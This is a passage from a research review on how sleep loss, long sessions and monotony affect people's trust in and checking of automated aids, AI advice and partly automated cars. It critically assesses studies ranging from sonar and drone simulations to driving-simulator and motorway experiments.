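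The two experiments suggest that a tired operator's checking depends on whether something prompts it. An alarm and a diagnosis on the screen give her a definite question, which she may answer more carefully than usual. But if a red light comes on at the edge of her screen while she is busy steering, she has no other prompt to look at it.

### Sleepless sonar operators and trust

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, later studied sleep loss and the use of an automated aid in military personnel trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats as part of their job. The aid highlighted places where a target was likely. It sometimes marked harmless objects and sometimes missed real targets, so operators had to check its cues and search the unmarked areas.

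The researchers analysed 36 of the 41 participants, excluding five because they could not confirm that these people had stayed awake for at least 24 hours. Each participant searched the images four times, first without the aid while still alert and then three times with it as they went longer without sleep. The aid behaved the same way each time, so any change across the last three sessions had to come from the operators.

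Detection accuracy with the aid stayed steady as the operators grew more fatigued, but their trust in the aid fell, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The change in confidence could affect checking, because an operator decides whether to look again at a highlighted object partly by how sure she feels. If that feeling no longer tracks her accuracy, she may recheck the easy cases and let the doubtful ones through.

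These changes are hard to attribute to fatigue because hours awake and experience with the aid increased together. People may trust an aid less simply because they have seen it raise several false alarms, and Smith and colleagues noted before reporting their results that repeated use alone might lower trust. The operators also never searched without the aid while tired, so the study can't show whether the aid protected their accuracy or they would have been as accurate without it.

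A small student project in Poland found the opposite relationship between sleep and trust. According to Science in Poland's *The less you sleep the more you trust robots, says new study*, volunteers from a student space club who had slept less reported more trust in Kalman, a Martian rover built at their university. Nobody assigned them to sleep more or less, and the club had been developing the rover for years. The members who slept least may have spent the most nights working on it, and they may have trusted it because they knew it well. The project also measured what people said about the rover, not whether they would check its work, so it is weak evidence against the Berlin result.

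### Robots and satellites

A sleep-deprivation study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston could have added a good deal to this evidence. Its registry record, *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors on Automation* (NCT02755493), lists 22 healthy participants aged 18 to 40 with experience in engineering or computer programming. Its aims included studying how trust relates to the appropriate use of automation designed to counter the effects of fatigue, which is close to the Berlin team's question.

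Participants carried out simulated missions six times over 72 hours: once on the first day, four times during the sleep deprivation and once on the fourth day. *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures* lists the time taken on each task among its main measures. All 22 people were in one group and completed the sessions in the same order, so practice would tend to hide some of the effect of lost sleep. The final session could help show how much people had improved through practice, if they had recovered by then.

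The software company TRACLabs describes what appears to be the same project on its web page *Automation Countermeasures for Fatigue*. Operators supervised NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut 2 in a simulated planetary mission, both when rested and when sleep-deprived. TRACLabs was also developing adaptive automation, which changes how much it does to make up for the effects of sleep loss. Its partners were Brigham and Women's Hospital and San Jose State University, and the National Space Biomedical Research Institute funded the work.

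The hospital registered the trial as completed, with an end date of May 2018, but the researchers do not appear to have published its results on trust or automation use. There are none in the registry entry or on the company's page. The field has few experiments, and repeated tests of 22 people through a long period without sleep could have shown whether the extra checking seen after 20 hours continues into a second night.

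*Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018) reports a different, smaller experiment, partly funded by the same grant. Each of eight people steered two small satellites at once across a laboratory floor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while avoiding simulated space debris. They did this after three nights with nine hours in bed and again after three nights with about four, in random order. The experimenter woke anyone who fell asleep during a trial, and the trial continued.

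The satellites did not avoid the debris automatically, so participants had no automated decisions to accept or reject. On some trials, a display aid projected where each satellite would be three, six and nine seconds later and warned when one came too close to something. Schneider and colleagues compared this aid with a plain display but did not measure whether people relied on the aid too much or too little.

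Short sleep had no clear effect overall, but the order of the two conditions mattered. In the second session, people who had been rested for the first and were now short of sleep kept the satellites going for about 56 seconds on average, compared with about 43 seconds for those who had been short of sleep first and were now rested. Only those who were rested first benefited from the display aid when reporting which way the satellites were moving. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people need to be rested when they learn a complex task, and that what they learn then carries over to a day when they are tired.

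This finding is tentative because the study had only eight people, and the task was so hard that only 12 trials (about 6.5%) ended without a collision. Still, it raises a question about the Berlin experiment, where the students who encountered the aid's failure during the day had completed their first full session with the aid a week earlier, after a night without sleep. If sleep loss made it harder for them to learn how to check a diagnosis, some of their seven errors may have come from poor learning at 4 a.m. rather than complacency while alert.

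The 2012 experiment makes this less likely, since people who had never used the aid while sleep-deprived followed a wrong diagnosis about as often. A group that was rested for both sessions would have settled this. It would also have shown whether students who encountered the failure at night did so well partly because they had first learned to use the aid by day. A new operator trained on the night shift would not have that advantage.

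## Do people rely on automation more as a long session wears on?

Even well-rested operators can tire from doing the same job for hours. Studies that start with rested people and track their reliance on an aid during a session have conflicting results. Students who supervised simulated drones for two hours relied on their aid less over time, while people who took an AI's advice on a series of short decisions mostly relied on it more.

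### The vigilance decrement

In standard laboratory tasks, most of the decline in vigilance happens in the first 20 to 30 minutes of a watch. So an operator who starts watching gauges at 8 p.m. could be noticeably worse at it by 8:30, long before she would call herself tired.

Researchers disagree about why people get worse at monitoring as a session goes on. Resource theorists attribute the decline to a shrinking supply of attention. They cite a 1995 meta-analysis in which See, Howe, Warm and Dember found that people's ability to tell signals from background falls more on harder tasks, as expected if harder tasks use up more attention. Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the decline comes largely from the way researchers design laboratory displays, which bore people and leave them with no sense of control. Other critics note that people who monitor for a living often get breaks from the task.

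In a 2005 drone simulation, Gunn and colleagues found that people got worse at detecting threat warnings during a 32-minute task. In another drone simulation two years later, Parsons and colleagues let participants destroy each threat with a mouse click after detecting it, and the decline disappeared. This favors boredom as the explanation, because detection held up even though the clicking added work. A resource theorist could reply that acting on a threat gives people a break from watching, so their attention can recover.

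On either explanation, people might lean harder on an aid as time passes, to save effort.

### Two hours with four drones

Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, tested whether people rely on automation more as a long session wears on. Their experiment had more participants than any of the sleep-loss experiments on decision aids. At the University of Central Florida, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The drones followed their routes automatically, and the students had something to do only about twice a minute, a low workload meant to produce passive fatigue. The team published a longer analysis of the same experiment in 2019.

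The students' most important job was to check images from the drones. In the easier task they counted green diamonds among other green shapes, and the aid highlighted one of eight possible answers. In the harder task they had to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones that differed slightly in size and gun length. The aid marked the tanks it identified as enemies and recommended whether to authorize a strike. Students then confirmed the recommendation or clicked the alternative. Each task came up 60 times, and an image disappeared if a student took too long.

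The aid was right 86.7% of the time for 67 students and 60% of the time for the other 64. The researchers chose these figures because Wickens and Dixon had found across 20 studies that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. Everyone first trained for about an hour with the aid they would use.

The researchers divided the two hours into eight 15-minute blocks and measured how often students agreed with the aid, how accurate their decisions were, and how many images they never opened.

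The long session clearly tired the students. Their scores for task engagement, which covers energy, motivation and alertness, fell sharply (d = 1.31, where 0.8 counts as large). Their distress did not rise, and they rated the workload below 40 out of 100 on average, so they seem to have been disengaged rather than overwhelmed. They also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes.

On the tank task, students with the poor aid kept up their accuracy for about 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Students with the good aid showed the same pattern, but weaker. The researchers suggest that the recovery was a final burst of effort, since students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. If so, much of the earlier decline came from low motivation, because students who had run out of attention could not have recovered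 just by seeing that the end was near.

As the session wore on, students agreed with the aid less on the tank task, and the fall was steeper with the poor aid. Their agreement showed no clear trend on the diamond task. The researchers had expected agreement to rise as the students tired.

The researchers compared how often the students agreed with the aid with how often it was right, and describe them as overdependent at first and underdependent by the end. For example, a student who agrees with a 60% accurate aid on 80 out of 100 images must be accepting at least 20 wrong recommendations. One who agrees with an 86.7% accurate aid on only 70 must be rejecting at least 16 correct ones. This comparison is crude, because someone can agree with the aid exactly as often as it is right and still accept the wrong recommendations.

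### Why did they stop following the aid?

The researchers argue that judging the aid is itself a task. A student who uses the aid has to look at the tanks, look at the recommendation and decide what to do if they conflict, while a student who ignores it only has to think about the tanks. On this account, tired students dropped the aid to save work, even though following the good aid would have been easier and probably more accurate. Trying to save effort can therefore lead people to use automation less as well as more.

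Agreement is an ambiguous measure, though, because it could also fall if students got worse at judging tanks. Even students who ignored the aid would agree with it whenever they reached the same answer. If students ignored the aid throughout, their own accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, and their mistakes were unrelated to the aid's, agreement would fall from about 72% to 57% with the good aid but only from 56% to 52% with the poor one. The actual fall was steeper with the poor aid. For that to happen without any change in how much students used the aid, those with the poor aid would have had to lose nearly four times as much accuracy as the others. It is more likely that they stopped following it.

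But they may have stopped because of experience, since they also saw more of the aid's mistakes the longer they worked. Over two hours, the poor aid gave about 48 wrong recommendations on the two image tasks, and the good aid gave about 16. Even a fully alert student would learn to discount an aid that was wrong 40% of the time, and would do so faster than with one that was wrong 13% of the time. The experiment cannot separate the effects of experience and fatigue, because no group saw the aid's mistakes at the same rate while staying fresh.

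The hour of training makes learning a slightly less likely explanation, because students had already seen their aid make mistakes before the session. But they may have needed longer to recognize its mistakes about tanks than its mistakes about diamonds, which anyone can check by counting.

If fatigue had made the students rely on the aid less, those who reported the least engagement should have agreed with it least, but the researchers found no such link. The test was imperfect because it compared agreement over the whole second hour with a questionnaire about only the last ten minutes, when many students may have perked up. Still, the experiment is better evidence that reliance fell over time than that fatigue caused the fall.

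An earlier version of the simulation, with a heavy workload, also led students to use the automation less, so neither overload nor monotony made people defer to it in this simulation.

### Tired drone operators in the US Army

A smaller study of professionals suggests that tired people may trust a good aid more and a bad aid less. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 Army drone operators in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Each spent an hour searching for a target in a flight simulator. An aid alerted them to possible armored vehicles, which they had to confirm or rule out. The alerts were 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half.

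The researchers tested whether this difference in accuracy would change operators' trust, so that they could use the method in later research on fatigue. It made no difference on two standard trust questionnaires. But operators with the accurate aid scored higher on one question about whether they believed the system rather than themselves when uncertain.

Wilson and colleagues then grouped the operators by how tired they said they felt afterwards. The gap in trust between the accurate and the inaccurate aid was 0.41 points among the least tired, 1.38 in the middle group and 5.02 among the most tired. Fatigue appeared to make operators more sensitive to the aid's accuracy.

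In both the Army study and the Florida drone experiment, tired people turned against a poor aid. The results differ for a good aid. The Florida students relied less on their 86.7% accurate aid over time, while the most tired Army operators trusted their 90% accurate aid more than the other operators did.

The Army result is weak evidence, however. Splitting 22 people by aid and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. The fatigue categories also look improvised. Scores from 0 to 1 counted as low, 1 to 2 as medium and 3 to 4 as high, which puts a score of 1 in two groups and a score of 2.5 in none. The study did not manipulate fatigue, and the operators rated theirs after the mission, so an hour with an aid that kept raising false alarms could have tired some of them. That would produce a link between fatigue and distrust even if fatigue had no effect on trust.

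The study also had no rested group, because operators had only one day off a week and none would give it up to take part. The researchers recorded how often operators clicked on the targets that the aid suggested but did not report the results. The study therefore provides some evidence of how much tired operators say they trust the aid, but none of how they use it.

### A tiring hour before working with a robot

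Researchers can separate fatigue from experience with an aid by tiring people on something else first, as engineers at Texas A&M University did in an experiment published in 2021. Sixteen students used a joystick to guide an industrial robot arm as it polished a metal plate along a winding path. Before one of their two sessions, they spent an hour on a memory test, pressing a key whenever a dot appeared where it had been two steps earlier. They rated their fatigue at 4.3 on a seven-point scale in that session and 2.1 in the other.

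In each session the students worked with two levels of help. With less help they steered the whole path, and with more help the robot took over at the corners. The tired students worked about 1% more slowly but just as accurately. The extra help made students about 6% faster and halved how far they strayed from the path. This benefit did not clearly depend on whether they were tired.

Students said they had less attention to give to the task when the robot did more of it, and an operator would need that attention if the robot made a mistake. But the experiment included no planted robot mistakes, and students could not refuse the robot's help, so it doesn't show whether tired people rely on a robot more. The effect of the memory test also seems to have worn off, since heart measurements suggested that students were recovering while they worked with the robot.

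Students who were tired in their first session also worked more slowly in their second, when they were fresh. The small satellite experiment on sleep loss produced a similar order effect.

### Growing reliance on AI advice

People may come to rely more on an AI program as they take its advice on one decision after another. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) say in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that overreliance increased over time in Zhang's earlier research, even when people used the AI in short sessions spread over a longer period. They conclude that people find it hard to stay engaged with a decision when a program gives them a finished answer.

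The research is less clear-cut than this. In 2023 Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, whether earlier studies had found overreliance only because their long series of tasks tired people out. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options. A simple statistical model's prediction appeared above each biography. The model was wrong once in every block of five, so the researchers could measure at ten points how many people accepted a wrong answer.

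Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session. The others did five at a time, with at least an hour between sessions. In each group, some people also saw explanations, which highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction. The table shows the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction in the first and last blocks, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' regression.

| | First block | Last block |
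|---|---|---|
| **One session, no explanations** | 47% | 60% |
| **One session, with explanations** | 47% | 60% |
| **Ten short sessions, no explanations** | 56% | 51% |
| **Ten short sessions, with explanations** | 58% | 71% |

Overreliance therefore grew in three of the four conditions. In short sessions without explanations it fell slightly, which the 2025 paper does not mention.

Fatigue is a poor explanation for this pattern. Breaks should have slowed the rise in overreliance if fatigue caused it, but overreliance rose just as fast among people who saw explanations and had a break after every five biographies. People with breaks were also more overreliant on average. The whole study took only about 23 minutes, although the vigilance decrement can set in within that time.

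Habit seems more likely. The regression estimates that people spent about 24 seconds on a biography at the start of the single session and 10 seconds at the end. Some of that speedup is practice, since people learn to spot the telling words. But they also agreed with the model more often, including when it was wrong, so they were probably reading less carefully as they got used to its answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may come to trust an AI over time, whether or not it deserves it.

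They leave the cause open, partly because the short sessions may not have been restful. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so annoyance rather than tiredness could have made them careless. The study was also small, with about 12 people per condition on average and one wrong prediction per block. A simpler analysis of each person's overall score found no significant difference between the conditions. The evidence for habit over fatigue is therefore suggestive at best.

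Accuracy alone can't explain why reliance rose with the biographies and fell with the drones, since the biography model was right 80% of the time and reliance fell even on a drone aid that was right 86.7% of the time. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that the aids saved different amounts of work. Someone who accepts a predicted occupation can skip reading the biography. Students judging tanks had only a small picture to look at, so following the aid saved them little, and comparing it with their own view took extra effort. If this explanation is right, a tired or bored operator will rely more on an aid when checking it is slow and less when doing the job herself is quick.

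The rested supervisors of the simulated space capsule fit neither pattern. Most of the checks they dropped were unnecessary, perhaps because their training had taught them which ones mattered.

### Reviewing AI output for hours

Many people now spend their working day checking text or code written by AI, or supervising AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that both tracked such workers' fatigue over several hours and measured how well they checked the AI's work.

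The closest study found for this report involved programmers. *When Help Hurts*, on the CHI 2026 map, reviews a paper that Guangrui Fan and three colleagues presented at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Sixty people worked on three programming tasks, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant reduced their workload, and they finished faster and wrote more correct code. But their stress and fatigue rose from task to task.

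Fan and colleagues also built an index of the effort spent checking the assistant's code, based on signs such as pauses, failed runs and rewritten lines. This index accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue, which suggests that checking AI output tires people. The study doesn't show that tired people then check less, and it was mostly confined to a single session.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the workload of people reading code, regardless of program size or the readers' experience. The paper's explanation, much like the one from the drone experiment, is that readers still have to understand the code and also have to manage the AI by comparing its output with their own understanding. The two programming studies found opposite effects of AI help on workload, possibly because an assistant can take over more work when people write code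 than when they read it.

Other recent evidence is self-reported. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 24 students said that long sessions with AI left them physically drained, and 47 said that their eyes hurt after reading many AI explanations. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study of workers that linked exhaustion to using too many AI tools that need human oversight. Neither report establishes that AI is the cause, since long hours at any screen can tire people, and neither measures whether tired users accept more mistakes.

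*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how often reviewers accept an agent's work as they tire, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Such records would help, but a rising acceptance rate alone would not show that reviewers were relying too much on the agent. A reviewer may accept more work at 5 p.m. than at 9 a.m. because she is tired, because she has become used to the agent, or because the afternoon's work was better. Planting known mistakes in the work throughout the day would show whether she lets more of them through as the day goes on.

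## Does supervising reliable automation make people tired?

Supervising automation can make people tired. In less than an hour in driving simulators, people who supervised a self-driving car became sleepier and less engaged than people who drove themselves. Drivers who were already tired were more likely to hand over the driving when they had the choice, but doing so did not relieve their fatigue.

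### Too much to do, or too little

In 2001 Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished two kinds of fatigue that come from the task itself, regardless of how much a person has slept. Active fatigue comes from making constant adjustments for a long time, such as steering and braking in heavy traffic. Passive fatigue is the kind a control room operator may develop during a quiet night.

Researchers tell active and passive fatigue apart mainly with questionnaires. The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which the psychologist Gerald Matthews and his colleagues developed, gives separate scores for task engagement and for distress (tension, low mood and lack of confidence). Participants also rate the workload, including how mentally demanding the task was. Both kinds of fatigue should lower engagement, and passive fatigue should lower it more. Active fatigue should also raise distress and workload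 ratings.

Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013), in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, tried to produce both kinds of fatigue. In their first experiment, 108 undergraduates spent 10, 30 or 50 minutes in a driving simulator. A third had to keep correcting for gusts of wind, a third drove normally, and the rest sat in a car that controlled its own speed and steering. The automation group only had to watch for a symbol that would mean the automation had failed, but it never failed. The table compares the wind and automation groups with the normal drivers after the drive.

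| | Wind gusts (active fatigue) | Automated car (passive fatigue) |
|---|---|---|
| **Workload** | Higher | Lower |
| **Task engagement** | Higher | Lower |
| **Distress** | Higher | No clear difference |
| **Sense of challenge** | Higher | Lower |

The students with the least work lost the most engagement, so fatigue does not simply increase with workload. The wind group's engagement also fell during the drive, but less than the normal drivers' did. Saxby and colleagues describe the windy drive as being as stressful as it was tiring.

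Drivers without automation found a short drive challenging, but after 50 minutes they rated the challenge about as low as the automation group did. Drivers with little to do on an empty road may therefore become passively fatigued even without automation.

The students in the automated car said they concentrated their efforts on the task about as much as the normal drivers did, and they were no more likely to say they had mentally avoided it. Their loss of engagement therefore doesn't look like a deliberate decision to save effort, although people may not notice or admit that they are trying less.

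### An emergency after the automation has switched off

Saxby and colleagues then tested whether these states affect safety. They assigned another 168 students to the same three conditions for either 10 or 30 minutes, with 28 students in each of the six groups. Afterwards everyone drove by hand for four minutes on a straight, flat road without wind. About two and a half minutes in, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

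Students who had been in the automated car took an average of 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds for the normal drivers and 1.16 for the wind group. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 4.4 meters in the extra 0.16 seconds the automation group took compared with the normal drivers. The automation group also took 1.02 seconds to start steering away, compared with 0.65 seconds for the wind group.

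These averages leave out 11 students who never braked and 22 who never steered. If students from the automated car were more likely to do nothing, the averages understate how badly they responded.

Most students in every condition hit the van, and those who had been in the automated car hit it most often. All 28 who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car hit it. Too few students avoided the van for the researchers to properly test whether a longer drive made a crash more likely.

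Steady lane position is a common measure of driving performance, and before the van appeared, the automation group kept a steadier position than the wind group. Judging fatigue only by how much a car weaves would have missed the automation group's slower reactions. Saxby and colleagues suggest that very steady steering may partly reflect limits on a driver's attention.

The students in the automated car may have braked slowly because they were less used to the simulator, rather than because they were tired. Everyone had a three-minute practice drive, but these students then had no control of the car for 10 or 30 minutes while the others kept driving. Their steady steering is some evidence against this explanation, but the road was easy, and braking suddenly for a van is a different skill from steering.

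The questionnaire results were also weaker in this second experiment. The automation group was significantly less engaged than the wind group, but not significantly less engaged than the normal drivers, and distress rose by similar amounts in all three conditions. Students filled in the questionnaire after the van incident, which may have distressed everyone enough to hide a difference between the groups.

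The students had been back in control for over two minutes when the van appeared, so whatever slowed them continued after the automation was off. Switching automation off shortly before a difficult stretch of road may therefore not be enough to make a driver alert again.

### Drivers who can choose

Saxby and colleagues assigned drivers to conditions with or without automation. Drivers who can choose when to use it might manage their fatigue better, for example by resting when the road is easy. Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, tested this with a monotonous 35-minute drive. One group could turn on full automation, and the other had to drive by hand throughout. In the last five minutes, automation was unavailable to everyone, and drivers had to respond to an emergency.

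Drivers who were more fatigued before they started were more likely to choose automation. This is the clearest evidence that tired people use automation more.

The group with the option to use automation ended up no less fatigued or stressed than the group without it. People who used automation also had a larger rise in distress, especially if they were prone to fatigue. When the emergency came, the group with the option was slower to start steering, which Neubauer and colleagues thought might be because optional automation is distracting.

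According to Matthews's slides, *Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention*, the experiment had 184 drivers. Of the 93 who had the option of automation, 44 used it and 49 drove by hand, which weakens the comparison between drivers with and without the option. If automation had given its users some relief, the average for all 93 would have shown only about half of it.

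Comparing the 44 users with the 49 non-users avoids that problem but creates another, because the participants chose whether to use the automation. The users may have become more distressed because the automation was unpleasant, or because they were already struggling when they turned it on.

The finding that fatigue led people to choose automation has a similar weakness. Neubauer and colleagues measured how tired people were when they arrived, but did not tire some people and not others. People who arrive tired may differ in other ways that could lead them to hand over the driving, such as disliking it more.

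The slides also cast doubt on the finding itself. They state that engagement before the drive predicted greater automation use, and a later set by Matthews, *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, repeats this. These researchers usually identify fatigue by low engagement, so, taken literally, the slides mean that the fresher drivers used automation more. The journal paper is the better authority, and the slides may have left out the word "low". Both sets also suggest a possible "vicious cycle", which makes more sense if the tired drivers were the ones who chose automation. Still, the main result on whether tired people use automation more needs to be replicated.

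The experiment tested whether drivers chose to use automation, not how carefully they checked it. The drivers had no diagnosis to verify, and the car drove itself reliably, so choosing automation was not overreliance. The finding is therefore compatible with the Berlin result, in which sleep-deprived students were assigned an aid and checked it more carefully. The same tired person could be quicker to turn automation on and more careful in checking it.

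### Does monotony cause sleepiness or reveal it?

People can be disengaged while wide awake, but supervising automation also seems to make them sleepy. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, reports three experiments with 59 people (19, 20 and 20) who were following their ordinary sleep schedules. Activity monitors worn for the previous two weeks showed that participants slept about six hours a night on average.

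Each person did two simulated drives of about 48 minutes on the same day, in random order, driving the car themselves in one and supervising a self-driving car in the other. In both drives they kept their hands on the wheel and pressed a button whenever they saw a road sign, which gave the supervisors a little to do. In the third experiment, people listened to music they had chosen.

Electrodes recorded slow rolling eye movements, which occur as people fall asleep. After each drive, participants rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale and took a five-minute version of the PVT. The table gives the averages, with supervising first and driving second.

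| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 (music) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow eye movements during the drive** | 14.5 vs 5.0 | 6.9 vs 0.8 | 5.8 vs 0.8 |
| **Sleepiness rating (1 to 9)** | 6.9 vs 5.4 | 6.6 vs 5.5 | 5.9 vs 4.7 |
| **Reaction time** | 318 vs 302 ms | 294 vs 273 ms | 265 vs 263 ms |
| **Lapses** | 2.3 vs 1.0 | 1.7 vs 0.6 | 0.5 vs 0.8 |

Eye movements and sleepiness ratings differed significantly in all three experiments. In the first two, people also had significantly more lapses after supervising. Reaction time differed significantly only in the second, although the first had usable reaction tests from just nine people. Music seems to have protected people's reactions, but they still felt sleepier and showed more signs of falling asleep when supervising.

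In the first two experiments, reactions were 16 and 22 milliseconds slower after supervising than after driving. The Berlin students, tested after about 20 hours awake, were 16 milliseconds slower than during the day. The comparison is rough, because the tests were probably of different lengths, but it suggests that less than an hour of daytime supervision can slow reactions about as much as that sleepless night did. Flynn-Evans and colleagues report reaction tests only after the drives, so they can't show how much of the gap arose because supervising slowed people and how much because driving kept them alert.

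One explanation is that monotony reveals sleepiness that was already there. Someone who has slept six hours may feel fine while cooking dinner and then fall asleep in front of the television, because watching it does nothing to hold back the sleepiness. On this account, steering and braking keep a tired driver awake, and automation takes that stimulation away.

Two of their results support this account. Each person did both drives on the same day, so lack of sleep alone cannot explain why they were sleepier in one than in the other. In the second experiment, people who usually slept less had more slow eye movements when supervising but not when driving, as one would expect if supervising exposed differences in sleep that driving had hidden.

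The link with sleep was not significant in the first experiment and was absent in the third. NASA states on its website that the effects were stronger in people who were more sleep-deprived, but the paper shows this clearly only for eye movements in one of the three experiments.

If monotony only reveals existing sleepiness, it should have little effect on well-rested people. Flynn-Evans and colleagues had no well-rested group, but Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021) found that partly automated driving had little or no effect on fatigue during the day, when drivers were alert, and that sleepiness rose mainly at night.

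The students in the Cincinnati simulator became less engaged in the automated car, but some of them may also have been short of sleep, so their results can't show that monotony tires a rested person. Monotony and sleep loss may both play a part. If so, a good night's sleep would protect an operator from nodding off at a quiet control panel, but the operator could still lose interest in it.

### Fifty minutes with nothing to do

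In a more recent simulator study, *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined how the body responds to using a car that drives itself but may ask the person to take over. They compared manual driving, an automated drive in which people did a memory task, and a 50-minute automated drive with nothing else to do.

People reported significantly more fatigue after the 50 minutes than in the other two conditions. Four in five showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. This fits what the students in the automated car reported, that they felt disengaged but were still trying. Coyne and colleagues describe fatigue as a failure to self-regulate adequately during automation.

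As people became fatigued, their heart rate fell and the intervals between heartbeats varied more. These changes usually mean that the autonomic nervous system, which runs the heart and other organs without conscious control, is being influenced more by the branch that calms the body than before, relative to the branch that prepares it for action. People also blinked more, and beta waves, which are fast brain waves associated with alertness, made up less of their brain activity.

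These signals could help engineers build monitors that detect when a driver is tired without asking her. But heart rate also falls when someone sits still and stops steering, so a monitor could mistake a relaxed, attentive supervisor for a tired one. Because the body's signals, the ratings and the signs of sleepiness agree, the case for fatigue as the explanation is stronger than it would be with any one measure.

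In the Texas A&M experiment, students rated themselves much more tired after doing a memory task for an hour. In Coyne and colleagues' automated-car study, a similar task left people less fatigued than doing nothing for 50 minutes. Mental work can therefore be tiring and still be less tiring than having nothing to do, at least for a while.

### A loop between tiredness and delegation

These results suggest that tiredness and delegation could reinforce each other. A tired driver hands over the driving and then has little to do. This makes her less engaged and sleepier, so she is less inclined to take the driving back.

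Researchers have tested some links in this loop much better than others. The effect of monotony on tiredness has the best support, because Saxby and colleagues, Flynn-Evans and colleagues, and Coyne and colleagues all found it by controlling what people had to do. Saxby and colleagues also showed that automation makes driving less demanding and less challenging.

The main evidence that tiredness leads people to delegate comes from the drivers who arrived fatigued and chose automation. NASA adds that some pilots report using autopilot as a backup when they are sleepy, which is consistent with this, but it does not measure how often they do so.

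None of these experiments tested whether tiredness caused by automation makes people use automation more. Neubauer and colleagues' drivers could turn on automation for five minutes at a time, so the same method could show whether each five-minute period makes a driver more likely to choose another. A stronger test would assign people to drive or supervise for the first half of a trip, then let everyone choose between the two in the second half.

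Even if sleepiness makes drivers use more automation and automation makes them sleepier, their sleepiness need not keep growing. In Flynn-Evans and colleagues' experiments, supervising instead of driving for the whole trip added about 1.3 points to people's sleepiness ratings. Suppose each extra point of sleepiness made a driver hand over another 20% of the trip (an invented figure). A driver who started one point sleepier than usual would use more automation, which would add about 0.26 points (0.2 × 1.3). That would lead her to hand over a little more, adding another 0.07, and so on. Her one extra point would level off at about 1.35.

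The loop would keep growing only if each extra point of sleepiness made her hand over more than three-quarters of the trip to the automation. A longer trip could strengthen the loop, because supervising for several hours might add more sleepiness than 48 minutes did.

The loop also may not apply to every kind of automation. In the two-hour drone simulation, students became much less engaged but followed their aid less often. Matthews describes a separate hour-long drone simulation with 101 students in his first set of slides. Less engaged students left more images unopened under a heavy workload, but engagement did not predict how often students followed the aid.

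The difference may again come from how much work the automation saves. Automated driving removes almost all of a driver's work, but it also leaves her with less to keep her awake.

The control room operator can become passively fatigued without ever deciding to delegate, because her plant runs itself whether she is tired or not. If she has also slept six hours a night all week, a quiet shift removes the activity that might have kept her awake.

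## Can a sleepy driver supervise a partly automated car and take back control?

Sleepy drivers can usually take back control when the car signals them to, but a few respond very slowly. People who have just woken from a nap often drive badly at first. It is less clear how well sleepy drivers can supervise a car that gives no warning, because most experiments have tested how drivers respond to an alarm.

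### What the driver has to do

SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in if the car makes a mistake, with or without a warning. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the car can drive itself in the conditions it is built for, so sleeping might be acceptable.

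Sleepiness causes different problems at Levels 2 and 3. At 120 km/h, a car travels 100 meters during a three-second microsleep. If a Level 2 car fails to react to a stationary vehicle in that time, the driver won't correct it, which is an omission error. At Level 3 the same microsleep usually does no harm, but the driver may be asleep or too groggy to take back control when the takeover request comes.

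Requests to take back control can be routine. *Misuse or abuse of automation?* (Wörle and Metz, 2023) describes the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz introduced in Germany, which worked only on certain stretches of motorway and at up to 60 km/h, so the driver had to take over whenever a stretch ended. German law lets drivers using a Level 3 system turn their attention away from traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to respond.

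### Sleepiness on a real motorway

Ahlström and colleagues compared manual and Level 2 driving among 89 drivers on a motorway in Sweden, by day after a full night's sleep and at night after sleep loss. They found that Level 2 automation made little difference to alert drivers during the day.

The night drives made people much sleepier, according to their own ratings and measurements of their eyes and heart rate. Automation made them slightly sleepier still, with higher self-ratings, longer blinks, smaller pupils, slower heartbeats and more of the brain waves that accompany drowsiness. The experiment can't separate the effects of sleep loss and the late hour, because every night driver was also short of sleep.

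Ahlström and colleagues leave open whether the car's help with steering and speed makes up for the extra sleepiness. It might, because a Level 2 car would normally stay in its lane if the driver nodded off, while an ordinary car can drift out. But if automation makes her nod off more often, she is more likely to be asleep on the rare occasion when the car makes a mistake. Whether she is safer overall depends on how often that happens.

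### How quickly drivers become drowsy

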